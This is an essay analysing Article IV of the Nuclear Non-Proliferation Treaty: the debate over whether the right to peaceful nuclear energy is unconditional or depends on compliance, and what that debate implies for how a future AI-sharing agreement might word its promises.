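# Entitlement to peaceful technology: Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent for AI

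## What Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty says

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, counts 190 member states, or parties. In Article IV, the parties preserve an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and promise to help one another do so. Governments have argued since the 1960s over how much that right covers and whether a state can lose it by breaking the treaty's other rules. The argument is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because an international agreement may one day promise poorer countries a share of that technology, and its drafters will have to decide what to call the promise.

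### The bargain

The treaty divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Five countries qualify: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The cutoff date means that no other country can ever qualify, including India, which first tested a device in 1974.

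Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive nuclear weapons, build them or seek help in building them. Article III requires the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept international inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament.

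People who work on the treaty often call this exchange the "Grand Bargain", though they do not always include the same things in it. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, an introductory course from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, describes a trade in which most states promise to give up the bomb and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to work towards giving up theirs. *A Broken Bargain?*, from the London think tank BASIC, adds the right to peaceful uses, as does *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* by Goodman (2026), who spent thirty years on nuclear policy at the US State Department. If peaceful technology is part of what other states received for giving up the bomb, then taking it away looks like breaking the bargain.

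A non-nuclear-weapon state must keep its promise from the day it joins, and inspectors check that it does, but Article VI, the other side of the trade, has no deadline and no inspectors. The EU consortium puts the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 60,000 weapons at their peak in the mid-1980s and about 8,000 in 2020. The nuclear-weapon states cite this reduction as proof of good faith, while many others find it too slow.

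### Why one technology serves both ends

The drafters could not simply allow the safe technology and forbid the dangerous one, because the two are largely the same. Natural uranium is almost all U-238. Only 0.72 per cent of it is U-235, the form that most reactors and uranium bombs depend on, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *What is Uranium?* (2023). Enrichment raises that share, usually by turning the uranium into a gas and spinning it in fast cylinders called centrifuges. The heavier U-238 moves towards the wall, while the lighter U-235 stays nearer the centre. Operators draw off the gas that is slightly richer in U-235 and repeat the process until the concentration is high enough.

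Most power reactors run on uranium with less than 5 per cent U-235, and some research reactors use up to 20 per cent. Specialists call uranium with 20 per cent or more highly enriched, and weapons-grade uranium starts at about 90 per cent.

Five per cent sounds a long way from ninety, but most of the labour comes early. Sébastien Philippe, a nuclear security specialist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, explains the reason in WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran’s nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026): at the start there is far more U-238 to strip away. Some rough arithmetic shows how much more. About 139 kilograms of natural uranium contain one kilogram of U-235. To reach 5 per cent, a plant has to remove some 119 kilograms of U-238. To go on from there to 90 per cent, it has to remove only another 19. (Real plants also lose some U-235 in their waste, which this sum ignores.)

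The machines can also be reused for higher enrichment. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980) is a history by an Egyptian diplomat who took part in the negotiations. It repeats a 1969 newspaper article's list of the centrifuge's selling points, one of which was that centrifuges designed for the early stages of enrichment could later do the higher ones.

A simple first weapon needs about 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, or more than 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation. Reactor fuel is enriched to only 3 to 5 per cent, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that the mass needed at that level is too large for a weapon that anyone could deliver. The worry is the enrichment plant that made the fuel. A country that owns one for good commercial reasons is already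 most of the way to weapons-grade material, though it would still have to design and build the weapon. Reprocessing, the chemical treatment of used reactor fuel, raises the same difficulty because it can yield plutonium for bombs.

### Inspectors and conferences

The treaty addresses this overlap through inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is older than the NPT. The agency's system of inspections and material accounts, known as safeguards, is meant to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Goodman describes the legal effect as a presumption that an activity under safeguards is peaceful unless the state has diverted material or hidden part of its programme. The agency's Board of Governors can formally find a state in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement.

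Article III contains two further rules that matter for Article IV. The first bars parties from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is subject to safeguards, so the treaty itself sets at least one condition on supply. The second requires safeguards to "avoid hampering" the parties' economic and technological development.

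The IAEA also spreads the technology. Much of its aid goes to uses other than electricity, such as radiation therapy for cancer. These uses are far more widespread than nuclear power stations, which 31 countries now operate. Goodman reports that the agency's yearly spending on assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, roughly 50 per cent more than growth in prices, population and membership would explain.

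The parties review the treaty's implementation at conferences, normally held every five years, where they try to agree on a text by consensus. The last three, in 2015, 2022 and April and May 2026, ended without one, and the next will meet in 2031. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute the latest failure largely to a sentence about Iran that the United States insisted on keeping and Iran would not accept.

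Many developing countries negotiate at these meetings through the Non-Aligned Movement, which has about 120 member states. In 2026 the movement nominated Iran as one of the conference's 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post, and the United States objected at length on the first day. Goodman writes that developing countries complain more often than others that suppliers' export controls infringe their rights under Article IV.

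### The two paragraphs, phrase by phrase

Paragraph 1 is a single sentence that begins "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting" the right to peaceful nuclear energy, a form of words lawyers use to protect something that already exists. Goodman infers that in 1968 the parties recognised a right they already had as sovereign states, rather than creating one. A Romanian delegate made much the same point that year, in a speech Shaker quotes with approval, calling the right inherent in each state's sovereignty. On this view, a country outside the treaty also has the right, though it cannot cite Article IV for it.

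Article IV calls the right to peaceful nuclear energy "inalienable". *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the ‘Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy’ Dilemma?*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, defines the word as "something that cannot be taken away or given away". Those are two different protections. A person may be unable to sell their liberty, for instance, and still lose it by committing a crime. Much of the dispute over Article IV is about which protection the drafters meant, and the word alone does not settle it.

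The right covers "research, production and use of nuclear energy". This wording is broad and names no particular technology. The treaty has no list of protected or forbidden activities, so enrichment is not listed as either. Goodman reads the treaty as generally allowing parties to enrich uranium as long as they do not do it for weapons, but as giving no party an explicit right to any specific technology.

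The treaty has two classes of member, so the phrase "without discrimination" makes sense only if it applies to peaceful technology. Romania thought the phrase too weak and proposed adding "on a basis of equality". Canada's delegate answered that the two expressions meant the same thing, and Romania dropped the proposal. Brazil tried twice, without success, to extend the right to nuclear explosives for civil uses.

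Only the last phrase limits the right, requiring parties to exercise it "in conformity with Articles I and II", which prohibit spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons. The phrase does not mention Article III, on inspections, but Goodman and the EU consortium both treat compliance with that article as a condition too. The omission matters because a state can break the inspection rules, for example by hiding a laboratory, without anyone being able to prove that it is building a weapon.

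Under paragraph 2, all parties "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, and have "the right to participate" in it. Shaker traces how this wording developed. The American and Soviet drafts of August 1967 included only a right to participate in exchanging information. Nigeria wanted to replace that right with a duty to facilitate, arguing that a right to participate is worth little unless the countries with the technology have to take part. The final text includes both the right and the duty. Italy, which lacked enough fuel of its own, pressed for the supply of nuclear materials and equipment, and the negotiators partly accommodated it by adding "equipment" and "materials".

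A second sentence adds that parties "in a position to do so" shall co-operate in developing peaceful uses further, with "due consideration" for the needs of developing areas. The text sets no amounts or timetable and names no suppliers. The phrase "fullest possible" can be read generously or narrowly. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, read it narrowly, telling a Senate committee that parties would co-operate only as far as they were able and might reasonably look for something in return. The EU consortium notes that there are still no agreed criteria for judging whether a state has met these obligations.

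### Three senses of "right"

The word "right" appears in both paragraphs of Article IV but has a different meaning in each. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished the meanings that lawyers tend to conflate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) explains his scheme with everyday examples. Three elements of the scheme matter here.

A *permission* is the absence of a duty not to do something. Anyone walking on a beach may pick up a shell. Nobody has to bring them one, and someone else may get to it first. (Hohfeld's own term was "privilege", but in ordinary speech a privilege is a favour that the giver can take back, so "permission" is clearer.)

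A *claim* exists when another party owes the holder something. An employee has a claim to wages because the employer has a duty to pay them.

An *immunity* protects its holder from having their rights changed. For example, the US Congress cannot require citizens to kneel before a cross every day, because the Constitution gives it no power to impose that duty.

Paragraph 1 is most naturally read as granting a permission. A party that builds a reactor for electricity breaks no duty under the NPT, and another party that declines to sell it the reactor does not infringe that permission. The paragraph also grants an immunity. At its narrowest, which is plain from the opening words, this means that no one may interpret the treaty so as to remove the right. Governments disagree about whether "inalienable" extends the immunity to protection against sanctions or supplier boycotts.

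Paragraph 2 gives states a claim to other parties' help with peaceful nuclear technology, but a weak one, because it is hard to say who owes what. When the United States presented the final wording at the UN General Assembly in 1968, its representative described the sharing of technology both as a right of the states without nuclear weapons and as a commitment to action by those able to contribute. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has made a related objection to supposed natural rights to goods such as health care. She argues that without institutions to assign the duty, nobody in particular has failed when the goods do not arrive. Article IV does assign the duty, but to all parties at once, so a government that cannot buy a research reactor would struggle to show which of the other parties had failed in its duty.

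Paragraph 1 of Article IV describes the right to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes as "inalienable". Paragraph 2 does not apply that word to the claim to assistance, which a poor country might value more.

### Entitlements and conditional privileges

Hohfeld's scheme helps to classify the benefits a state has, but benefits also differ in what happens when someone wants to withdraw them. An entitlement is a benefit held as of right, so whoever withdraws it must justify doing so. A conditional privilege can be withdrawn when its holder fails to meet the terms. Suppose a saleswoman receives a salary and has the use of a company car for as long as she meets her targets. The car is a conditional privilege, so the firm can take it back if she misses them. Her salary is an entitlement. The firm may have lawful grounds for withholding it, but it must give a reason that would satisfy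 a court, and her colleagues are likely to take her side until it does.

Governments have judged nuclear offers against the rights they believed they already had. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed reliable supplies of reactor fuel for countries that would renounce enrichment and reprocessing. On its face, this was a conditional privilege on fairly good terms, and it would have spared those countries the cost of building their own plants. But Goodman recalls that some of them suspected an attempt to deprive them of a right.

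Whether an agreement on AI provokes the same reaction could depend on how its drafters describe the benefits it shares. These might be computing power, access to AI systems or a share of the money AI earns. The agreement could promise them as rights, or offer them only while a country keeps certain safety rules. If a country broke those rules and the others suspended its access, it would lose the same things under either wording. Would other governments, particularly in developing countries, think the suspension less legitimate because the agreement had called the access a right?

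## The case that the right cannot be made conditional

Iran's government holds that other states may not attach conditions to the right in Article IV. On 19 March 2026, less than three weeks after the United States and Israel began bombing the country, Iran submitted a working paper (NPT/CONF.2026/WP.21) to that year's review conference. MP-IDSA quotes its main claim, that the right to nuclear energy is "not merely a privilege" and that parties must uphold it "without any condition or discrimination". In the terms used above, Iran is claiming an entitlement rather than a conditional privilege.

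Iran had made many of the same points in a 2024 paper with the same title, *The inalienable right to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy*. That paper called the right one of the treaty's fundamental objectives but did not contrast it with a privilege, so Iran's language had hardened by 2026. Other governments share parts of the argument, though few go as far.

### From sovereignty to a bargain already paid for

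The argument starts with the claim that the treaty did not create the right. Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna, in *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026), writes that the treaty "reaffirms" an inherent right. On this view, the parties to the NPT cannot revoke the right to use nuclear energy as a government can revoke a driving licence, because they never issued it. This alone does not show that the right cannot be made conditional. States give up freedoms they already have in almost every treaty, and the non-nuclear-weapon states gave up the freedom to build a bomb in this one.

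Iran therefore relies on the opening words of Article IV, which rule out any interpretation of the treaty that would affect the right. In the 2024 paper it infers that measures against the spread of weapons "should not restrict or hamper" developing countries' exercise of the right. The Vienna mission likewise writes that safeguards inspections must not affect the right, which it says includes a full national fuel cycle, with every stage from mining uranium to enriching it and reprocessing the used fuel. On this view, an inspection rule that interfered with a peaceful fuel cycle would have to give way.

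However, Iran cites the sentence selectively. In both of these documents, and again at a May 2026 meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Main Committee III* (2026), it stopped at "without discrimination" and left out "in conformity with Articles I and II", the phrase that limits the right. Iran is not claiming a right to weapons, since it always keeps the words "for peaceful purposes".

The treaty does not list the activities it protects, so Iran has to show separately that the right covers enrichment. Iran cites the final documents of the 1985, 2000 and 2010 review conferences, in which the parties agreed to respect each country's choices about its fuel cycle. Sokolski (2010), who urged governments to reinterpret the treaty in *The Untapped Potential of the NPT*, acknowledged that most foreign ministries, including the American one, affirm the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and that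 the 2010 conference had ruled out any new reading of Article IV that would "limit" it.

The complaint about unequal treatment rests on the words "without discrimination" in Article IV. Suppliers usually class enrichment and reprocessing as sensitive and are reluctant to export the technology, especially to developing countries. Iran replies that the treaty contains no ban on transfers "based on sensitivity". Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are non-nuclear-weapon states with enrichment plants on their own soil. If the right belongs equally to every party, Iran can fairly ask why the same activity is acceptable in those countries but suspect in a developing one.

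In a 2024 book chapter that MP-IDSA quotes, the legal scholar Xinjun Zhang observed that advanced industrial countries with the interest and capacity to pursue sensitive activities may in practice enjoy a "broader" inalienable right than others. This can happen without anybody intending it, because a rule against spreading a technology does not burden a country that already has it. The NPT openly drew one line between countries with its 1967 cutoff for nuclear-weapon states. Controls on sensitive technology draw another between early and late developers, and no treaty text specifies where it falls. Zhang also asks whether developing countries have a right to sensitive activities when the definition of "sensitive" keeps changing. A country might join the treaty, plan a fuel cycle over twenty years and then find that suppliers had come to regard part of it as dangerous.

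Still, a right held without discrimination can have conditions. If suppliers refused to sell enrichment plants to anyone, or if every non-nuclear-weapon state had to accept the same extra inspections, nobody could complain of unequal treatment. The discrimination argument is effective against the current system, in which some countries kept what others may not acquire, but it is weaker against a condition that binds everyone.

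Iran also cites the "avoid hampering" rule in Article III, partly to complain about funding. The IAEA pays for inspections out of its regular budget but relies on voluntary contributions for technical assistance. Iran calls these contributions unpredictable and open to the donors' political motives, and it wants the agency to end the difference. The complaint has some force for a poor country that wants radiotherapy machines, because funding for assistance is less secure than funding for inspections. It is weaker as an argument against conditions, because the "avoid hampering" rule governs how inspectors work and presupposes the inspections themselves.

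The Grand Bargain is the part of the argument with the widest appeal. As MP-IDSA notes, Iran signed the treaty on the day it opened. On this account, the nuclear-weapon states have benefited ever since from Iran's promise not to build a bomb, but have not kept their side of the bargain. In *Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi*, delivered to the review conference, Iran's ambassador in Vienna accused them of 55 years of non-compliance with their duty to disarm (Najafi, 2026). A new condition on peaceful technology would then demand a further concession for something that non-nuclear states were already promised in return for giving up the bomb, and the demand would come from states that still have not disarmed.

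This argument is strong for a country with a clean record. But renouncing the bomb is a continuing obligation rather than a one-time concession made in 1968. If a state breaks its promise, the others can say that it no longer meets its side of the bargain. The argument then depends on whether the state did break its promise, and on who is entitled to decide.

### Hampering the right as a breach of the treaty

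Iran goes further and claims that states restricting peaceful nuclear work are themselves violating the treaty. Its Vienna mission wrote in April 2026 that any measure meant to hamper the right, "fully or partly", "materially breaches the Treaty" and violates its object and purpose. In the law of treaties, a material breach includes the violation of a provision essential to a treaty's object or purpose, and it can give other parties grounds for suspending or ending the treaty. Iran therefore has a legal reason to call peaceful use a fundamental objective, since obstructing a minor provision would be a less serious breach.

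Suppliers that stopped fuel deliveries to a country that had hidden a laboratory from inspectors would see themselves as enforcing the treaty. On Iran's reading, they would be breaking it and would have to justify the suspension. Najafi applied this reasoning to the United States, which had publicly demanded that Iran abandon its fuel cycle and had then, with Israel, attacked its nuclear sites. Days before the attacks of February 2026, the deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that the right was non-negotiable. According to Iran News' *Iran Declares Peaceful Nuclear Energy an “Inalienable and Non-Negotiable Right”*, he added that nobody could suspend or revoke it as a precondition for talks.

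The breach claim is very broad. "Any measure" would cover a refused export licence as well as an air strike, yet Article III itself forbids some exports to places without safeguards. Iran accepts safeguards conditions when it makes concrete requests. In the 2024 paper, it asked suppliers to lift their restrictions for states that have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. It also asked for a total ban on nuclear trade with countries outside the NPT. That request is hard to reconcile with the idea that the right comes from sovereignty, because India and Israel are sovereign too.

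Iran could answer that non-members remain free to develop nuclear energy on their own and lose only foreign help. That would be consistent, but Iran would then be treating foreign help as a benefit of membership, and such benefits come with conditions.

### Joyner and the treaty as a contract

The breach claim depends on peaceful use being one of the treaty's essential purposes. In *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2011), Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, argued that it is. According to a critical review from the Arms Control Association, Joyner gives the treaty three equal purposes (stopping the spread of weapons, disarmament and peaceful use) and regards it as a contract in which each side made concessions in return for others. Part of the evidence is that the nuclear-weapon states' first drafts dealt only with non-proliferation, and the articles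 on peaceful use and disarmament were added after states without the bomb joined the negotiation. The reviewer accuses Joyner of choosing facts selectively but accepts this part of the history.

If the treaty's purposes are equal, nobody may use one to limit another. According to a summary published by the Rising Powers Initiative, Joyner argues that the nuclear-weapon states, led by the United States, have given non-proliferation disproportionate priority since the Cold War. Joyner holds that this misreading of the treaty supplied the legal foundation for their policies on civilian nuclear trade. Joyner's argument thus supports Iran on the general point that a supplier cannot justify a restriction merely by saying that it serves non-proliferation.

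Carnegie, a Washington think tank, invited Joyner to debate the question with Christopher Ford, who had delivered the American statement on Article IV at the 2005 review conference (Carnegie 2011). In his opening remarks, published by the Hudson Institute as *Misinterpreting the NPT*, Ford praised the book as the best legal case yet for a view he thought wrong. He first objected that American diplomats had coined the phrase "three pillars" in the 1980s, so it cannot express what the negotiators meant in 1968. This is a fair warning about the phrase, but Joyner's evidence about the drafts does not depend on that phrase.

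Comparing the treaty to a contract raises a more serious problem for anyone who wants an unconditional right. When a builder stops work halfway through, the customer may usually stop paying. By the same reasoning, a supplier that restricts trade with a law-abiding state has broken the bargain, but so has a state that breaks its own promises, and that state can hardly insist that everyone else keep theirs. Joyner's reading therefore gives states much stronger protection against new terms than against the consequences of a breach.

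### How far other governments go

Most of Iran's diplomatic support comes from the Non-Aligned Movement. On 4 May 2026, Indonesia, speaking for the movement's NPT members, affirmed a sovereign right to the full national fuel cycle and insisted that any decision to put fuel production under multilateral arrangements would need consensus (Non-Aligned Movement, *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia*, 2026). Indonesia also said that using an interpretation of the treaty as a pretext to block technology transfers is inconsistent with the treaty's object and purpose. This position is close to Iran's breach claim.

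But the movement quoted Article IV to the end, including the words about Articles I and II that Iran leaves out. It referred to the "safeguards obligations" that states have assumed and described the IAEA as the only authority competent to verify them. It asked that countries develop small modular reactors, a newer and more compact type of power plant, in conformity with the NPT and their safeguards agreements. In the passage that MP-IDSA quotes from the Non-Aligned Movement's working paper, *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy* (2025), the movement similarly says that each party may set its fuel-cycle policy in accordance with its "rights and obligations under the Treaty".

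The movement is less consistent on exports. In its May statement it called on the conference to reject "any restrictions" on the exchange of what peaceful programmes require, but elsewhere in the statement it objected to "undue restrictions", which implies that some restrictions are proper. The statement can therefore support either a strict or a moderate version of the claim.

Russia came closest to Iran on enrichment. In *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, it told the conference that the treaty does not restrict the fuel cycle or the quantity, composition or enrichment level of the material a party may hold. But it also said that states must not divert the material to weapons and must keep it under IAEA safeguards, so Russia does tie the right to inspection. Russia also has a commercial interest in open trade. Kondratenkov counted 110 Russian-designed power units built around the world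 and more than 20 under construction abroad, two of them in Iran.

China emphasized trade. Shen (2026), in *Statement by Amb. SHEN Jian of the People's Republic of China*, delivered on 5 May, said that efforts against proliferation should not undermine the legitimate rights of all countries, "especially developing countries". Shen opposed using export controls for "decoupling" or geopolitical ends, an objection that extends well beyond reactors and that China has also raised at the UN General Assembly. Shen did not claim a right to enrich in the speech. At a later meeting, China asked other states to remove "excessive and unreasonable restrictions", which again allows for reasonable ones.

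Cameroon proposed the most precise wording at the same meeting. Any measure denying or limiting the right would need a justification under the treaty's own provisions, and the parties would review such measures periodically. Cameroon also wanted the agency to drop conditions on technical assistance that were "unrelated to safeguards", which accepts the conditions that are related to them. This is very nearly an entitlement, with all the parties judging the reasons for any limit. It would probably be easier to defend than Iran's position, because it does not depend on the claim that a state keeps every benefit whatever it does.

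Iran also softens its language in some settings. In 2026 its Permanent Mission in Geneva published a statement supporting peaceful uses "in accordance with the rights and obligations" of the NPT, wording that the Non-Aligned Movement or the United Arab Emirates could have accepted. The UAE Mission to the UN calls the right inalienable and adds that states must exercise it in conformity with the treaty. But at the review conference, just after Britain had argued that the right was conditional, Iran rejected "any conditionality". Much of the apparent agreement that the right is unconditional is agreement that suppliers have imposed the wrong conditions, or have imposed them without consultation.

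### Would it protect a weapons programme?

Under an unconditional right, a state that wanted a bomb could build enrichment plants, stockpile material close to weapons grade and answer every complaint by citing Article IV.

Defenders of the position reply that the right covers peaceful purposes only and that Article II still prohibits weapons. The IAEA's inspectors, not rival governments, are responsible for detecting diversion. Najafi told the conference that all of Iran's enriched uranium had always been under the agency's supervision, "up to its last gram", and that no diversion had been reported. Iran also told the Conference on Disarmament in 2026 that it was ready to address any concerns and ensure that its programme stayed exclusively peaceful.

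Iran told the review conference that the NPT sets no numerical limit on enrichment, so enrichment to 60 per cent is "not in and of itself prohibited". In December 2026 its Vienna mission gave the same reply to the idea of a 3 per cent limit, according to Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026), a report from Iranian state television. Iran's description of the NPT is correct.

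Inspectors can account for every gram of a uranium stockpile and report truthfully that nobody has diverted any, but they cannot know what its owner will decide to do next month. If the uranium is already highly enriched, there may be little time by then for anyone to respond. MP-IDSA cites a 2025 IAEA estimate that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. By the arithmetic used earlier for reactor fuel, a plant that has reached 60 per cent has already removed more than 99 per cent of the U-238 it must remove to reach 90 per cent.

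The reply also depends on whose judgement counts. In the 2024 paper Iran asked the parties to agree that no state should face limits on its rights "based on allegations of non-compliance". That is reasonable for accusations by other states, because the accusers are often rivals, and Israel, which has helped to bomb Iran's facilities, is outside the NPT. But Iran applies the same standard to formal decisions. It dismissed a resolution of the IAEA Board of Governors as politically motivated and narrowly passed, and said it could not replace the agency's own technical assessments.

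The Non-Aligned Movement also objects to states politicising the IAEA, while expressing full confidence in the agency's impartiality. A developing country could consistently hold that the right gives way once the IAEA has established a breach. Iran sets a higher bar by requiring proof that material has been diverted. Under that standard, a state that had built a secret laboratory but not yet diverted any declared uranium would keep the right.

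## The case that the right depends on compliance

Iran holds that a state keeps its right until someone proves that it has diverted nuclear material. Its critics think a state can lose the right for less, but they disagree about what a state with a clean record may do. On the moderate reading, it may enrich uranium as long as it does so openly and under inspection. On the strict reading, no state without nuclear weapons has a right to make nuclear fuel, whatever its record.

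### What a state must do to keep the right

Goodman gives the fullest account of the moderate reading, which treats the right as part of states' wider sovereign right to use natural resources. On this reading, whether a state may enrich uranium depends on whether doing so would breach Articles I, II or III. Article IV protects activities that those articles do not prohibit, but not a programme that operates in secret or one that makes or transfers weapons.

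A state with a secret laboratory would keep its right under Iran's standard but loses the protection of Article IV under Goodman's, because its work is presumed peaceful only while inspectors can see it. Goodman's test is also much easier to apply, because inspectors can establish that a state hid a building but can rarely establish what its leaders meant to do there.

The treaty's wording is a weak point for this argument, since Article IV(1) mentions only Articles I and II. Sokolski (2010) argues in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* that a non-nuclear-weapon state that refused inspection would implicitly violate Article II, so a state cannot conform to Article II while ignoring Article III. The parties also referred to Articles I, II and III in the final document of their 2000 conference.

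Some developing countries accept the longer list of articles. The Dominican Republic told the 2026 conference that parties have the right "in accordance with articles 1, 2 and 3" (United Nations, 2026). The United Arab Emirates called the right inherent but tied its exercise to full compliance with safeguards. Even Iran once said, in *Khoshroo's Statement to the Third Preparatory Committee* before the 2005 conference, that a state "naturally" had to exercise the right in conformity with the treaty's articles.

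The moderate reading also allows sanctions, which Iran claims breach the treaty. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq, North Korea and Iran after the IAEA's board had found each of them in non-compliance. It acted under the UN Charter, which makes it responsible for international peace and security. The IAEA likewise suspended rights and privileges of membership. Both bodies are older than the NPT, and Goodman argues that the treaty did not reduce their powers. The "avoid hampering" rule also does not stop anyone from penalising a state that breaks its safeguards agreement.

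On Goodman's reading, the right is therefore still an entitlement, though a state can forfeit it. A state that follows the rules keeps the right even if other governments change their minds, and anyone who wants to restrict it must point to a breach.

### Findings, beliefs and export licences

The United States has argued for a looser test. In 2004 its representative told a preparatory meeting that at least four parties (Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea) had used or were using the treaty as "cover" for weapons work, according to the United Nations' *Nuclear non-proliferation treaty being used as ‘cover’ by four states*. In *NPT Article IV*, Ford told the 2005 review conference that Article IV does not protect violators from the consequences of a breach, including measures that other states take "jointly or separately" against their nuclear programmes. In Ford's view, states that broke Articles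 I, II or III should lose assistance from other governments and the IAEA.

Goodman starts from violations of IAEA safeguards. Ford said that suppliers should withhold help if they "believe" that a state is pursuing a weapon or has not fully complied with its safeguards agreement. Ford also listed warning signs, including undeclared facilities, purchases through front companies, heavier security than a civilian site needs, and a programme that makes much more sense for building bombs than for generating electricity.

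These are sensible concerns for an exporter. A supplier can refuse a sale without a formal finding of violation, because it never owed the customer that sale. But Ford also wanted suppliers to halt the use of equipment already delivered to a violator, and to demand its destruction or return. That would do far more harm than a refused sale to a country that had built its electricity supply around an imported reactor, and under Ford's test it could happen because one foreign government had wrongly concluded that the country was in violation. The case for such a step is much stronger after a formal finding by the IAEA's board.

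Ford and Goodman agree that no party has to supply any given technology to any given country, even one in good standing. Ford took the phrase "fullest possible" exchange in Article IV(2) as an admission that co-operation may have limits. Goodman adds that the negotiators considered but did not adopt amendments that would have created such duties.

Most exporters of nuclear goods co-ordinate their refusals through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which they set up after India's 1974 nuclear test. Its guidelines go beyond the NPT by covering dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, and by setting stricter rules for enrichment and reprocessing. On 4 May 2026 the European Union described export controls as fundamental to meeting the obligations in Article III, according to the United Nations' *(Main Committee II) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026).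 It also said that they help legitimate trade by making it predictable. The claim about trade is plausible, since exporters are more likely to sell to buyers whose controls they trust.

The Non-Aligned Movement told the same session that any restriction on transfers to a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement goes against the letter and spirit of the treaty. This is the basic agreement that Article III requires. The movement in effect accepted that benefits depend on compliance, but insisted that a state with this agreement has complied.

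Suppliers often want more than a safeguards agreement. Since the 1990s the IAEA has offered an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and sites. The EU treats the agreement and the protocol together as the current standard of verification. Egypt replied that the protocol is voluntary and that any attempt to make it compulsory would clearly violate the treaty. Egypt has the stronger legal argument, because a state cannot breach an agreement it never signed. But not all developing countries share its view, and Costa Rica urged suppliers to make the highest safeguards standards a condition of export.

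### The strict reading

Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official who runs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in Washington, has argued for the strict reading for many years. The 2010 collection he edited includes Robert Zarate's "The Three Qualifications of Article IV's 'Inalienable Right'" and reprints an older essay by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules". Sokolski put Eldon Greenberg's chapter on peaceful nuclear energy in the part on Article III, which covers inspection, rather than with the chapters on Article IV. That placement reflects the strict reading's central idea that an activity counts as peaceful only if inspectors can keep it peaceful.

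Sokolski's own argument starts from the purpose of Article III, which is to prevent states from diverting civilian material to weapons. Inspectors can do this at an ordinary reactor, but Sokolski holds that they cannot do it reliably at a plant that enriches uranium or separates plutonium. He concludes that the treaty does not protect making nuclear fuel, because it does not protect an activity that inspectors cannot reliably safeguard.

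Sokolski adds an economic argument. In the preamble, the parties speak of sharing the "benefits" of peaceful nuclear technology. Reprocessing loses money, and a country with a few reactors can usually buy enriched fuel for less than it would cost to make. Sokolski reasons that if these activities bring no benefit, there is nothing to share. This argument is much weaker than the one about safeguards, because governments subsidise many unprofitable industries for security or prestige, and Article IV does not require profitability.

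Sokolski uses Article V to show that parties can change their reading of the treaty without amending its text. The article promised non-nuclear-weapon states a share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use for digging canals and mines. No state ever requested or offered the service. Cleaning up the radioactive debris would have cost more than using ordinary explosives, and India's "peaceful" test of 1974 looked to most suppliers like a weapons test. Governments eventually came to regard any nuclear explosion as illegitimate.

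The example shows that a promise in the NPT can lapse, but this one lapsed because nobody wanted what it offered. The treaty had also always forbidden non-nuclear-weapon states to own explosive devices. Several of those states do want enrichment, and some have run plants for decades, so taking away a right they still use would be different from letting an unused one lapse.

In August 2025 Sokolski and Sharon Squassoni published "Actually, the NPT doesn't guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Goodman cites the article in support of the moderate reading, for the point that the treaty gives no explicit right to any specific technology. Both camps accept that point, but Goodman thinks a state under safeguards has permission to enrich because nothing in the treaty forbids it, while Sokolski wants governments to interpret the treaty as forbidding it.

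### The American position in 2026

American officials have moved towards Sokolski's view. Ford told the 2005 conference that the treaty was "silent" on whether a compliant state had a right to the full fuel cycle. He did not say that the treaty ruled out such a right, and the American plan to confine enrichment and reprocessing to countries that already had working plants was presented as a new standard, to which other parties would have to agree. Given Ford's statement, Sokolski oversimplified in 2010 when he listed the United States, with Japan, Germany, Brazil and Iran, among the governments that took the right to cover almost any nuclear activity with a conceivable civilian use, provided inspectors visited occasionally.

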